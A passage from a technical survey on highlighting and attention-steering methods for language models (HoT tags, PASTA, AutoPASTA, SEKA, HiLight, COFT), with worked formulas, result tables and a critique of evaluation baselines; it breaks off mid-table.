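| Chain of thought | 81.5% |
| Repeated question, no tags | 83.2% |
| Repeated question, tags in the question only | 83.2% |
| Repeated question, tags in the answer only | 83.3% |
| Repeated question, tags in both (HoT) | 85.6% |

Repetition accounts for 1.7 of the 4.1 points. Tags in both places add the other 2.4, but tags in only one place add almost nothing, so the tags seem to help by linking a fact to the step that uses it. One dataset of algebra problems, AQUA, accounts for more than 40% of those 2.4 points. On a wider set of 17 datasets, with the two Gemini models and five runs each, repetition gained 0.5 points over chain of thought and HoT gained 1.8.

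The researchers also moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average but stayed 1.2 points above chain of thought. The researchers suggest that the models kept tagging sensibly despite the bad examples.

Tags did not increase the attention on tagged facts in the last layer of the two Llama models. The facts received 2.3% of the attention with tags and 2.8% without, while the tags themselves received 4.5%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a tag's vector may contain information about the words it encloses. This is possible, but attention weights are too unreliable as explanations to confirm it.

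The tags in an answer may not match what the model used, just as the words that a model lists as its reasons may not. Correct tags also don't guarantee correct reasoning. In one answer, the model identified the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, it failed to tag one of three field goals in a passage about American football and answered that there had been two. Readers can miss such errors, especially because the tags make them more inclined to accept an answer.

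Copying can also change the text. One passage mentions 1,003 immigrants, including 802 men and 231 women and children, but these numbers don't add up. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 201 instead of 231 in its copy, which makes the total correct, and its answer then didn't match the expected one. On a set of long puzzles that averaged 3,244 tokens, the copied questions averaged only 608, so most of the text must have been missing. The model still has the original question in its prompt, but its tags cover only the text it copied.

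Smaller models benefited little from HoT prompts. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which often tagged the wrong things or repeated the examples, and by 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming. Training on tagged answers worked better. On five tasks that weren't in the training data, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 15.1% before this training, 19.2% after training on ordinary chains of thought, and 27.0% after training on tagged ones.

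### Steering attention

Tags and asterisks only add text to the prompt, and older language models often responded badly to them. Zhang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B to answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. It produced valid JSON in 60.0% of cases when the instruction was unmarked, 18.6% when it was in asterisks, and 4.6% when it was in quotation marks.

Their method, PASTA, instead changes the attention weights while the model runs. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that a particular attention head gives to token j when it updates the vector at position i. PASTA replaces this weight with

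Aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ if token j is marked

0.01 × Aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ if it isn't

where Cᵢ is the number that makes the new weights add up to one. In effect, it divides the attention to every unmarked token by 100 and then rescales everything.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them marked, and a head gives each token the same weight of 0.001. The marked tokens have 0.02 of the attention and the others 0.98. Dividing 0.98 by 100 leaves 0.0098, so the marked tokens' new share is

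0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0098) ≈ 0.67

The marked tokens' share of attention at this head rises from 2% to about 67%. The unmarked tokens keep the other 33%, and the heads that PASTA doesn't change treat them as before, so unmarked text can still influence the answer.

Steering a selected group of attention heads works better than steering all of them. PASTA tests each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeps the heads that rank highly on every task. For LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best.

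Some of the gains were large. When the researchers marked the first sentence of a biography, which mentions the person's occupation, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at naming the occupation rose from 87.4% to 95.3%. Each CounterFact prompt contains an old fact and a new one, such as that a basketball player now plays baseball. The researchers marked the new fact, and the model assigned it a higher probability than the old one in 99.6% of cases, compared with 58.5% without steering. The new facts are invented, so this test measures how reliably the model follows marked text, true or not.

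Emphasising one requirement can also make a model neglect another. With GPT-J, another older model, marking the JSON instruction raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

### Letting the model choose the key sentence

PASTA needs someone to mark the text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, introduced AutoPASTA, in which the language model does this itself:

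1. The model reads the question and the source text and quotes the sentence that supports the answer.
2. A small network turns the quotation and every sentence of the source into vectors and finds the source sentence closest in meaning. This corrects copying errors.
3. The model answers the question from the original text, with its attention steered towards that sentence.

If a question requires several facts, the model quotes a sentence for each. For example, finding the length of the tidal estuary on which the town of Branford lies requires two facts from different parts of the text. Branford is on Long Island Sound, and the sound is 110 miles long. Vicuna-7B, an open model, answered "Long Island Sound" without steering and "110 miles" with it.

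The researchers tested AutoPASTA on Natural Questions, where one passage contains the answer, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several. They selected the heads to steer using either the dataset being tested or the other one. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. "Sentence added" means the prompt repeated the key sentence after the source text, without steering.

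| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | Sentence added | Steered, heads from same dataset | Steered, heads from other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 5.9 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 18.1 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.6 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
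| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.9 | 50.9 | 58.3 |

Steering raised the score by 2 to 16 points in every case, while repeating the key sentence made little difference or lowered it. Strangely, heads from the other dataset sometimes worked much better than heads from the same one. The paper's text also lists 40.5 as the 8B model's score, but the table lists it as the 70B model's, so some of these results may be misplaced.

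Finding the key sentence may account for only a small part of the improvement. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, steering attention towards the entire source text, and away from the rest of the prompt, raised exact matches from 42.6% to 54.9%. Steering towards the key sentence raised them to 58.1%, so about four-fifths of the gain came without selecting a sentence. The pattern is the same under a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching answers (63.3 without steering, 73.2 with the entire text and 75.4 with the key sentence).

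AutoPASTA also finds suitable heads faster. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so testing every head takes 1,024 evaluations. AutoPASTA first steers all the heads of one layer at a time, which takes 32 evaluations, and then tests the individual heads in up to six of the best layers, which takes at most another 192. This 224-evaluation search gave slightly better results on Natural Questions than the full search (15.4% exact matches against 14.8%). The strength of the steering mattered less, as results changed little whether the method divided the other tokens' attention by 50 or by 3,000, although in the earlier example the marked tokens would get 51% of the attention at 50 and 98% at 3,000.

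### Highlights and stated confidence

Highlighted text can also affect a model's confidence estimates. These estimates are well calibrated if, for instance, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Language models tend to be overconfident, including when they justify their answers in free text. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had four language models classify disaster tweets and extract the words that supported each classification. The models extracted these words either in the same step as the prediction or in a separate step used to estimate confidence. Extracting words before or after the prediction could improve the confidence estimates.

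When dela Cruz and colleagues replaced valid extracts with irrelevant ones, the models' stated confidence fell significantly. This drop is useful if a poor extract signals a poor prediction. But if the prediction is right and only the extract is wrong, lower confidence makes the confidence estimate less accurate. The result covers only one task.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Later work on steering shows that some of the gains persist. Li and colleagues tested PASTA on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models from 2025, along with their own method, SEKA. PASTA has to store the full table of attention weights, so it can't use FlashAttention, a widely used technique that saves time and memory by not storing this table. SEKA avoids the problem by changing the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model computes any attention. In its simplest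 form,

k′ = k + gPk

where k is the original key vector, g sets the strength, and P keeps only the part of k that lies in certain directions. To find these directions, the researchers pair the same text with a relevant and an irrelevant question and compare the resulting key vectors.

Suppose k is (2, 1), the direction that indicates relevance is the first coordinate axis, and g is 0.5. Then Pk is (2, 0) and k′ is (3, 1). A query of (1, 1) now gives an attention score of 4 instead of 3, while a query of (0, 1) still gives 1. SEKA therefore emphasises a marked token more for some queries than for others, unlike PASTA.

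The table compares both methods against plain asterisks, using the larger model of each family. In the pronoun task, the model must rewrite a biography with "they" instead of "he" or "she".

| Model and task | No marks | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, CounterFact | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, occupations | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, pronouns | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
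| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, occupations | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 |

Steering still has a very large effect when the prompt contains two conflicting facts. On the other two tasks, these models did well without marks, and asterisks alone provided much of the remaining improvement, unlike with LLaMA-7B. Both models did worse on the pronoun task with PASTA. PASTA also increased the time per prompt with Qwen3 8B from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, while SEKA added only 0.03 seconds.

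Models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Using SEKA to steer attention towards the middle passages clearly improved accuracy when the answer was in one of them. Applying SEKA to all the passages could make the problem slightly worse, so it helps to know roughly where the answer is. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model in this test.

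Other methods differ in how they choose the strength and the heads. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes *SpotLight*, which steers all heads and adjusts the strength so that the marked instruction gets at least a target share of the attention. All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

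Tags work without such access, and a program can learn where to put them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, train a small model to tag up to 15% or 25% of a text for a larger model, Qwen3 14B, which stays unchanged. For each training example, the small model draws four random masks, or choices of what to tag, and the larger model answers once with each. Training then makes a mask more likely if its answer scores above the average of the four, and less likely if it scores below. This is essentially the estimator that Lei and colleagues used for their selector, and it needs no human highlights.

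HiLight did better than hand-written instructions and automatically optimised prompts on all four tasks. The largest gain was in predicting a shopper's next purchase from a long history of product reviews, where a single relevant remark is easy to miss. The correct product appeared among the top ten suggestions 27.5% more often than with hand-written instructions. Tagging key text within the full prompt helped on both this task and HotpotQA, while keeping only the tagged text helped on this task but hurt on HotpotQA, where the model needs the surrounding text to connect facts. The small model's tags also improved the answers of other language models without further training.

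### Reasoning models and misleading marks

There is less evidence on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. Nguyen and colleagues show one example of HoT with such a model, DeepSeek-R1. It wrote the tagged question and answer only after it had finished thinking, so the tags can't have helped its reasoning.

Part of HoT's advantage will probably shrink in these models. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) entered each prompt twice. A language model's vector for a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so in the second copy every token can draw on the whole question. When the models answered directly, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. When they reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference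 in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues think it helps less here because step-by-step reasoning often already begins by repeating parts of the question. These results don't rule out a benefit from HoT's tags themselves.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can still lower a language model's accuracy, which is the problem highlighting is meant to solve. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models that can't reason this way. Marking the relevant text might help, though the experiment didn't test that.

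Wrong marks are a risk for the same models. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added false cues to medical questions, some pointing to misleading evidence and others to a wrong answer. When the cue pointed to misleading evidence, R1-14B chose the wrong option it favoured in 63% of cases, OSS-120B in 43% and GPT-5.4 in 21%. All three rates were far higher than without a cue, and R1-14B's overall accuracy fell from 47% to 20%. Cues pointing to a wrong answer misled all three models even more often, including GPT-5.4 in 49% of cases. These cues add a suggestion to the prompt, whereas a highlight only emphasises existing text, so a misplaced highlight may do less harm. But these figures and the CounterFact results, in which models followed marked statements that were false, suggest that a model often won't correct a user who marks the wrong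 sentence.

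## Selecting from paragraphs down to words

A selector can keep or mark whole paragraphs, sentences or single words. Large units include context but also a lot of irrelevant text, while small units are precise but easy to misread on their own. Coarse-to-fine selection uses several granularities to get some of the benefits of each. In the strict sense, a method first picks large units and then looks for smaller ones only inside them. This also saves time, because a fast model can discard most of a long document before a slower one processes the rest.

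### Sentences first, then the answer

In *Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents*, Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues (2016) built a system of this kind to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. One question is how many people died in the tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri. The answer, 158, is in the article's fifth sentence.

A fast model first scores every sentence. It averages the word vectors of the question and of each sentence separately, passes both averages through a small network, and converts the scores into probabilities over the sentences. A slower recurrent network then processes only the chosen sentence and generates the answer.

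Nobody had labelled the right sentences, so the sentence selector learns from the answers. Its reward for choosing a sentence is the log probability that the second network gives to the correct answer after reading that sentence. As in Lei and colleagues' model, REINFORCE is used to estimate the gradient. Because this estimate is noisy, training starts by treating the first sentence that contains the answer's exact words as the right one, then gradually switches to the reward.

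The comparison model was a recurrent network that read the first 300 tokens of each article. The coarse-to-fine model could choose from the first 35 sentences, up to four times as much text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two datasets. WikiReading Long has questions about facts such as a person's place of death, and its documents average 1,200 tokens. WikiSuggest has questions that people type into Google, and its documents are about 6,000 tokens long.

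| Text given to the answering network | WikiReading Long | WikiSuggest |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 tokens | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| One selected sentence | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Two selected sentences | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| First sentence that contains the answer | 43.9 | 60.0 |

One well-chosen sentence was about as useful as 300 tokens, and the system processed the text 6.7 times as fast. With two sentences, it was 3.5 times as fast.

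The last row comes from a search that is given the expected answer. On WikiSuggest it scores 14.6 points higher than one selected sentence, but this gap overstates how much a better selector could gain, because the search can find a sentence containing the expected answer even if the question makes no sense. When Choi and colleagues examined 50 of the model's errors on this dataset by hand, they attributed only three to sentence selection and 24 to bad questions or answers in the data. On WikiReading Long, sentence selection caused eight of 50 errors, while 29 occurred because the document didn't contain the evidence.

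The approach helps less when the answer is near the start of a document. This is usually the case in the ordinary version of WikiReading, where the first 300 tokens gave 75.6% and two selected sentences gave 74.5%. The system in *A Coarse to Fine Question Answering System based on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore chooses at each step whether to answer from the current text or to select sentences and continue with them. It can also reject an answer it judges to be wrong.

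*LongLLMLingua* (2023) applies the same idea to a language model's prompt. It first scores whole documents for their relevance to the question, then removes less useful tokens within them. According to the survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), the method also uses the document scores to order the documents, so that important ones don't get lost in the middle of the prompt, and to set how heavily it compresses each one.

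Because the scores depend on the question, the method has to compress the same documents again for every new question. Its developers also warn that the document stage may work less well when the connection between question and text is subtle. For the question about Branford's tidal estuary, for instance, a document that gives the length of Long Island Sound may not mention Branford. If the document stage discards or heavily compresses that document, the second stage can't restore it.

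### How errors compound

In a strict scheme, the needed text has to survive every stage. If r₁ is the chance that the first stage keeps it, and r₂ and r₃ are the chances that the next two keep it once they receive it, the chance that it reaches the model is

r₁ × r₂ × r₃

If each of three stages keeps the needed text 90% of the time, the text remains after all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If a question needs two passages, and each is kept or dropped independently of the other, the chance of keeping both is 53%.

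The most obvious remedy is to keep more text in the early stages. If the paragraph stage keeps enough to raise r₁ to 0.99, the total rises from 73% to 80%, but later stages have more text to process. Selecting a second sentence has this effect in Choi and colleagues' system. Their selectors chose the sentence with the answer in 72% to 74% of the WikiReading Long documents that contained it, and a second sentence gave the system another chance to include the answer.

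Marking text instead of deleting it avoids most of the problem. Li and colleagues tested this with HiLight, their small model for tagging text that a larger model then reads. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

| Text given to Qwen3 14B | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full text, no marks | 55.6 |
| Full text, random marks | 52.1 |
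| Only the text that HiLight tagged | 52.5 |
| Only the top sentences from a ready-made ranking model | 56.8 |
| Only the text kept by a selector trained to delete | 56.3 |
| Full text with HiLight's tags | 60.6 |

The selector trained to delete used the same design and training procedure as HiLight. It did better than deleting everything HiLight hadn't tagged, probably because its training penalised the loss of useful context. Even so, deletion gained about one point over the full text, while tagging gained five.

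HiLight scores single tokens, merges neighbouring ones into spans, and can bridge short gaps between them, so the size of a unit isn't fixed in advance. The version used for HotpotQA gave high scores to 72% of the tokens that human annotators had marked as supporting facts. A method that deletes low-scoring tokens could remove the other 28%.

*Look Twice* (2026) compares several granularities in a system that answers questions about images using retrieved text. Marking all the retrieved text helped only marginally, and marking sentences was generally more effective than marking whole passages. Keeping only the selected evidence substantially improved results on the InfoSeek dataset but could remove useful context on E-VQA. Whether deletion is safe evidently depends on how much the answer relies on the surrounding text. HiLight's results fit this, since deletion kept most of the gain in predicting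 shoppers' purchases.

### How COFT chooses what to mark

*Coarse-to-Fine Highlighting* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced COFT, the best-known method for marking text at several granularities. COFT puts asterisks around key text in a reference document, as in the markup for bold type, and a language model then answers from the marked document.

The first step finds entities (names and important nouns) in the question. It adds their direct neighbours in Wikidata, a public database of relations between entities, and keeps only those that appear in the reference text. For example, one question asks which country or city has the most nuclear power plants. Its entities are "country", "city" and "nuclear power plants", and the step adds "United States" and "France" from Wikidata. It then drops "France" because the reference text doesn't mention it.

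The second step gives each remaining candidate a weight, which is the product of two quantities. One is a variant of a standard measure from text search:

TF-ISF(e) = (count of e in the sentence / words in the sentence) × log₂[words in the text / (count of e in the text + 1)]

The name stands for "term frequency–inverse sentence frequency". The first factor is high if the entity makes up much of its sentence, and the second is high if the entity is rare in the whole text. Despite the name, the formula doesn't count sentences.

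The other quantity is self-information, a measure of how surprising the entity is to a small language model, Llama 7B, that has read the question and the preceding text. For an entity made of tokens t,

I(e) = −Σ log₂ P(t | question, preceding text)

and the weight is

w(e) = TF-ISF(e) × I(e)

Suppose a reference text has 512 words, and one of its sentences has 16 words and mentions "nuclear power plants" and "United States" once each. The whole text mentions the plants seven times and the United States once. Suppose also that Llama gives the words "nuclear power plants" a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits of self-information, and "United States" a probability of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. The weights are then

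nuclear power plants: (1/16) × log₂(512/8) × 4 = (1/16) × 6 × 4 = 1.5

United States: (1/16) × log₂(512/2) × 10 = (1/16) × 8 × 10 = 5

The second weight is more than three times the first, mostly because of the difference in surprise. Lv and colleagues interpret a higher weight as greater importance for answering the question. But the question comes earlier in Llama's input, so words that the question makes less surprising get lower weights. The connection to the question must therefore come mainly from the first step, which picks the candidates.

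The third step decides how much to mark. The share of units is

τ = 0.5 × (length + informativeness)

where both quantities run from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. A text with a length score of 0.5 and an informativeness score of 0.7 has a τ of 0.6, so COFT marks the top 60% of units. A text at the top of both scales gets every unit marked, and one at the bottom of both gets none.

At the word level, the units are the candidate entities. At the sentence level, COFT adds up the weights of the entities in each sentence and marks the highest-scoring sentences. The sentence in the example scores 6.5. COFT scores and marks paragraphs the same way.

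COFT can be set to select paragraphs, sentences or words. It weights the smallest units first, then adds up their weights to get the weights of larger units. A combined version marks words, then extends the mark to a whole sentence if more than a third of its words are marked, and to a whole paragraph if more than a third of its sentences are. COFT is therefore not strictly coarse-to-fine, because it never chooses words within a paragraph it has already chosen.

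The marks also don't explain the model that answers, because Wikidata, a formula and Llama determine them before ChatGPT or GPT-4 receives the text. Lv and colleagues show an example in which marked words received more attention in Vicuna-33B, but this only suggests the marks had an effect.

Word-level marks can miss the answer to a question, as another example shows. Someone asks when a television show with two wrestlers, the Miz and Maryse, starts. The reference text says that the show "will premiere in 2018", and COFT marks "Maryse", "Miz" and "show" but not "2018". Marking terms from the question directs the model to the right sentence, but anyone who saw only the marked words couldn't answer.

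### COFT's results on factual errors

Lv and colleagues' largest gains are on FELM (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of ChatGPT answers divided into segments that experts labelled as correct or incorrect. The world-knowledge part has 184 answers with 532 segments, 147 of which contain errors. The F1 score measures how well a model finds the faulty segments, in some tests with the help of a reference text. FELM tests whether a model detects errors in existing text, not whether it makes fewer errors when it writes, although Lv and colleagues describe their results as reducing hallucination.

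The table gives F1 scores for word-level marks and several variations. "Science" is FELM's science and technology part. The paper labels the GPT-4 scores for highlighted words alone as ChatGPT's, apparently by mistake.

| Input | ChatGPT, world knowledge | GPT-4, world knowledge | GPT-4, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text without marks | 25.2 | 53.6 | 34.7 |
| Random words marked | 52.6 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
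| Random candidates marked | 76.2 | 77.9 | 73.4 |
| Every candidate marked | 77.9 | 80.1 | 36.3 |
| Highlighted words alone | 69.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| COFT | 81.6 | 87.3 | 77.9 |

COFT beat the retrieval baseline by 56.4 points with ChatGPT, but random highlights achieved almost half of that gain, raising the baseline score from 25.2 to 52.6. With GPT-4 on science, they achieved about 85% of COFT's gain. These results contradict Lv and colleagues, who say that random highlights can't improve the results and conclude that COFT is good at identifying the key words. On world knowledge, only Vicuna-33B fits their description, as highlighting random words lowered its score from 48.7 to 35.8.

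At least part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than choosing the right words. The choice of words still seems to matter, since COFT beat random marks by 29 points for ChatGPT and 25 for GPT-4 on world knowledge. Most of that difference comes from restricting the marks to candidate entities. ChatGPT scored 77.9 with all candidates marked and 76.2 with a random selection of them marked. Choosing candidates by weight, the most elaborate part of the method, scored only about five points higher than choosing them at random. When Lv and colleagues removed the step that finds candidates, ChatGPT still scored 74.6.

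GPT-4's science results are weak evidence that marking too much is harmful. When every candidate was marked, its score fell to 36.3 and it found only 23.1% of the errors. But the scores for other fixed amounts rise and fall erratically. Marking 40% of the candidates gave 65.1, marking 60% gave 48.1, and marking 70% gave 68.7. There is no apparent reason why marking 60% should be so much worse than marking 40% or 70%. With only one score for each setting, much of the drop to 36.3 could be noise.

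### Was the baseline comparable?

The most puzzling result is the 69.7 for highlighted words alone. In an example from the paper, the question is whether any US president was shorter than five feet, and ChatGPT has to judge a statement that James Madison was 5 feet 4 inches tall. The reference text confirms his height, but COFT highlights "James Madison", "feet" and "inches" and not the numbers. The highlighted words alone therefore don't give Madison's height, although ChatGPT may have memorized it.

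Yet ChatGPT scored 69.7 with such fragments and 25.2 with the baseline's retrieved text. Other differences between the two tests more likely explain this gap, which Lv and colleagues take as evidence that COFT accurately identifies supporting facts.

They did differ. Lv and colleagues took the two world-knowledge baselines and GPT-4's science baseline from FELM's own results instead of running them again. FELM's prompt includes one worked example and asks for the numbers of the faulty segments, or "ALL_CORRECT" if there are none. COFT's printed prompt has no worked example and asks for a list with True or False for every segment. A model can easily overlook errors with the first format, and ChatGPT found only 19.7% of them. The second requires a decision about each segment. (The second is also ambiguous, because it asks whether each segment contains errors without saying whether "True" means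 that it does.)

The reference texts may not have matched either. Chen and colleagues divided FELM's reference pages into 512-token chunks and gave the model the chunk that best matched by word overlap. Lv and colleagues describe their reference texts only by average length. FELM's results are for the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the COFT paper names the models without dates. The FELM paper reports 532 world-knowledge segments, while the COFT paper reports 567.

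The baseline was also very weak. A program that called every segment faulty would find all 147 errors, with a precision of 147/532, or 27.6%. Its F1 score would be

2 × 27.6 × 100 / (27.6 + 100) ≈ 43

This is well above ChatGPT's 25.2 with retrieved text. Against this trivial strategy, random marks gained about nine points, not 27.

Lv and colleagues added a request to pay close attention to the most relevant content to the baseline prompts. ChatGPT's score with retrieved text rose only from 25.2 to 25.7, so a general instruction to pay attention can't explain COFT's gain. But this test doesn't rule out the answer format or the reference text as causes. The paper doesn't report a test of COFT's own prompt and reference text without the asterisks, which is needed to tell how much of the 56.4-point gain comes from marking.

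Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Word-level COFT with ChatGPT scores 84.4 on science and 81.1 on writing and recommendations in the main results, but 85.5 and 75.2 in the tests of individual components. When a small version of GPT-2 replaced Llama as the source of self-information, the reported scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are identical in every column, so one set is presumably a copying error. One F1 score is given as 78.7, but the precision of 84.7 and recall of 63.2 listed with it would give 72.4. These discrepancies are too small to explain the lead over the baseline, but they are as large as the gains credited to the weights.

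The results on other tasks are more believable, because there Lv and colleagues ran the models on unmarked text themselves. On Natural Questions, marks raised ChatGPT's exact matches from 49.8% to 53.9% when all the supplied documents were relevant, and from 25.9% to 33.6% when 80% of them were irrelevant. On reading comprehension questions from Chinese high school English exams, ChatGPT's score rose from 65.6% to 73.4%. GPT-4's rose from 78.9% to 89.1%, but chain-of-thought prompting without marks had already raised it to 87.9%. These gains of roughly 4 to 10 points are similar to those from other prompt highlighting methods. The prompts for marked text also contained an extra instruction about the marks, so these comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the marks.

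Marking the text also helped somewhat when the relevant information was in the middle of a prompt. In one test with five document positions, moving the relevant document from first to third lowered ChatGPT's exact matches from 28.1% to 20.5% in unmarked text, and from 35.6% to 31.0% in text marked by COFT.

No independent group seems to have repeated the FELM experiment. The leaderboard that Chen and colleagues maintain for the benchmark has no entry for COFT. Its highest F1 score over all subject areas is 48.3, for GPT-4.

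### Designing a fair test

A fair test keeps the model, question, reference text and answer format the same, and changes only the marks. The basic comparison is between a prompt with the chosen marks and the same prompt without them. An instruction such as "pay attention to the marked text" should stay in the unmarked prompt in some neutral form, since it may have an effect of its own. HoT needed a similar control because its tags came with a repetition of the question.

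Random marks help to separate the choice of words from the presence of marks. They should match the chosen ones in number, length and type of unit. But a method that beats random marks hasn't necessarily improved on plain text, because random marks can be harmful. On HotpotQA they lowered exact matches from 55.6% to 52.1% in HiLight's tests, while on the shopping task they slightly raised the share of correct products in the top ten, from 2.26% to 2.38%. The whole effect of marking can be divided into two parts:

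chosen − unmarked = (random − unmarked) + (chosen − random)

For HiLight on HotpotQA, the overall gain of 5.0 points combines a 3.5-point loss from adding random marks and an 8.5-point gain from choosing which text to mark. Reporting only the comparison with random marks would therefore overstate the benefit by 3.5 points. COFT's results allow a rough estimate of the gain from choosing the text, but not of the effect of random marks.

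Marking everything tests whether a method has to be selective. If it works as well as marking only the selected text, the benefit probably comes from drawing attention to the reference text in general, as most of AutoPASTA's gain on one dataset did. For a method like COFT, this control can mark either every candidate or the entire text. COFT's 77.9 comes from marking every candidate, so it doesn't measure the effect of bolding every sentence.

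Giving the model only the marked text is essentially a sufficiency test for marks chosen in advance. The test also needs a run with no reference text, because the model may know the answer from memory. Without that run, a correct judgement on the Madison question based on "James Madison", "feet" and "inches" would look like evidence that these words were sufficient.

Testing a model with the right sentences marked by a person shows how much a better selector could help. A large improvement means the selector is the weak point, while no improvement means a better one won't help. HotpotQA already includes human annotations of the supporting facts, so this test takes little extra work there. It is more informative than looking up the sentence that contains the answer, as Choi and colleagues did, because a sentence can contain the right string without supporting the answer.

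Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method, asking five language models to mark the evidence themselves before answering. On the shopping task, this raised the share of correct products in the top ten by 3% to 8% relative to unmarked prompts, while HiLight's marks raised it by 9% to 19%. Readers need this comparison to judge whether training a separate marker is worth the effort.

Final accuracy doesn't show which stage of a multi-stage method loses the evidence. Suppose the right paragraph is kept for 95 of 100 questions, the right sentence for 90, and the right words for 60. Most of the losses happen at the word stage. Finding this out requires annotated evidence at each level. An evaluation also needs to measure how much text each stage keeps, since a stage that keeps everything has perfect recall.

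Granularities are hard to compare because larger units contain more words. With τ at 0.6, paragraph-level COFT marks about 60% of the text, while word-level COFT marks 60% of the candidate entities, perhaps a few per cent of the text. A difference between their results could be due to the size of the units or the amount marked, so a fair comparison fixes the number of marked words. Strict coarse-to-fine selection should also be compared with a one-stage selector that has the same word limit.

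The level also has to be chosen on separate data, because picking the best of three after seeing the test scores would make a method look better than it is. In the main results on FELM, the word level scored highest in six of nine combinations of model and subject, and the paragraph level in the other three. In *Look Twice*, however, the sentence level was generally the better choice.

The methods' computing requirements differ more than you would expect from their accuracy scores. COFT took 4.50 seconds per example with ChatGPT, compared with 4.45 for plain retrieval and 7.24 for a method that makes the model check its own draft. HiLight lengthens the prompt by less than 1%, and its tagger for HotpotQA usually takes under 0.34 seconds, while the larger model takes 9 to 20 seconds. But training the tagger for the shopping task required 12,000 answers from the larger model, and each task normally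 needs its own tagger.

The length of the text matters too, since long inputs are the main reason to select text. When Li and colleagues added irrelevant documents to HotpotQA, HiLight's relative gain in exact matches shrank from 9.0% at about 2,000 tokens to 3.9% at 32,000. Its gain in F1 was 5.0% at the shortest length and 4.0% at the longest, with no steady trend in between. Gains measured on short texts may therefore be larger than those on the long documents people would want to use such a method on.

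## What highlights do for human readers

A highlight can do well on every test of the model and still be useless to its reader. The easiest way to check whether it helps is to compare it with text that people have marked. A more direct way is to show people highlights and see whether they make better decisions.

### Scoring agreement with people

DeYoung and colleagues use three measures of agreement, none of which requires an exact match. Token-level F1 compares individual words. Suppose a person marks the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the reason for an appearance rating, and a model marks the four words "delicious. a very pleasant". The two spans share three words, so

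precision = 3/4 = 0.75

recall = 3/6 = 0.5

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

That score is respectable for a highlight that doesn't include the colour. Marking "ruby red-amber color" would score only slightly higher, at 0.67, because F1 gives "a" and "color" equal weight.

Intersection over union, the phrase-level measure described earlier, counts a phrase as found only if the shared words make up more than half of the words covered by the two spans together. Here they make up 3/7, or 0.43, so the model gets no credit.

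The area under the precision-recall curve is used for methods that output attribution scores instead of a mask. It summarises precision and recall at every cut-off. Suppose a person marked two words of a five-word text, and a method ranks those words first and third. The top word alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while the top three words have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. Multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at that cut-off and adding the results gives an area of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

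All three measures treat the human highlight as complete, but in several datasets annotators marked only enough text to justify the label. A model therefore loses precision if it highlights a valid reason that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for some of the test texts to reduce this problem.

They also measured how well annotators agree, using F1 and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. If two people agree on 90% of the words but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

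| Dataset | κ | F1 | Texts compared |
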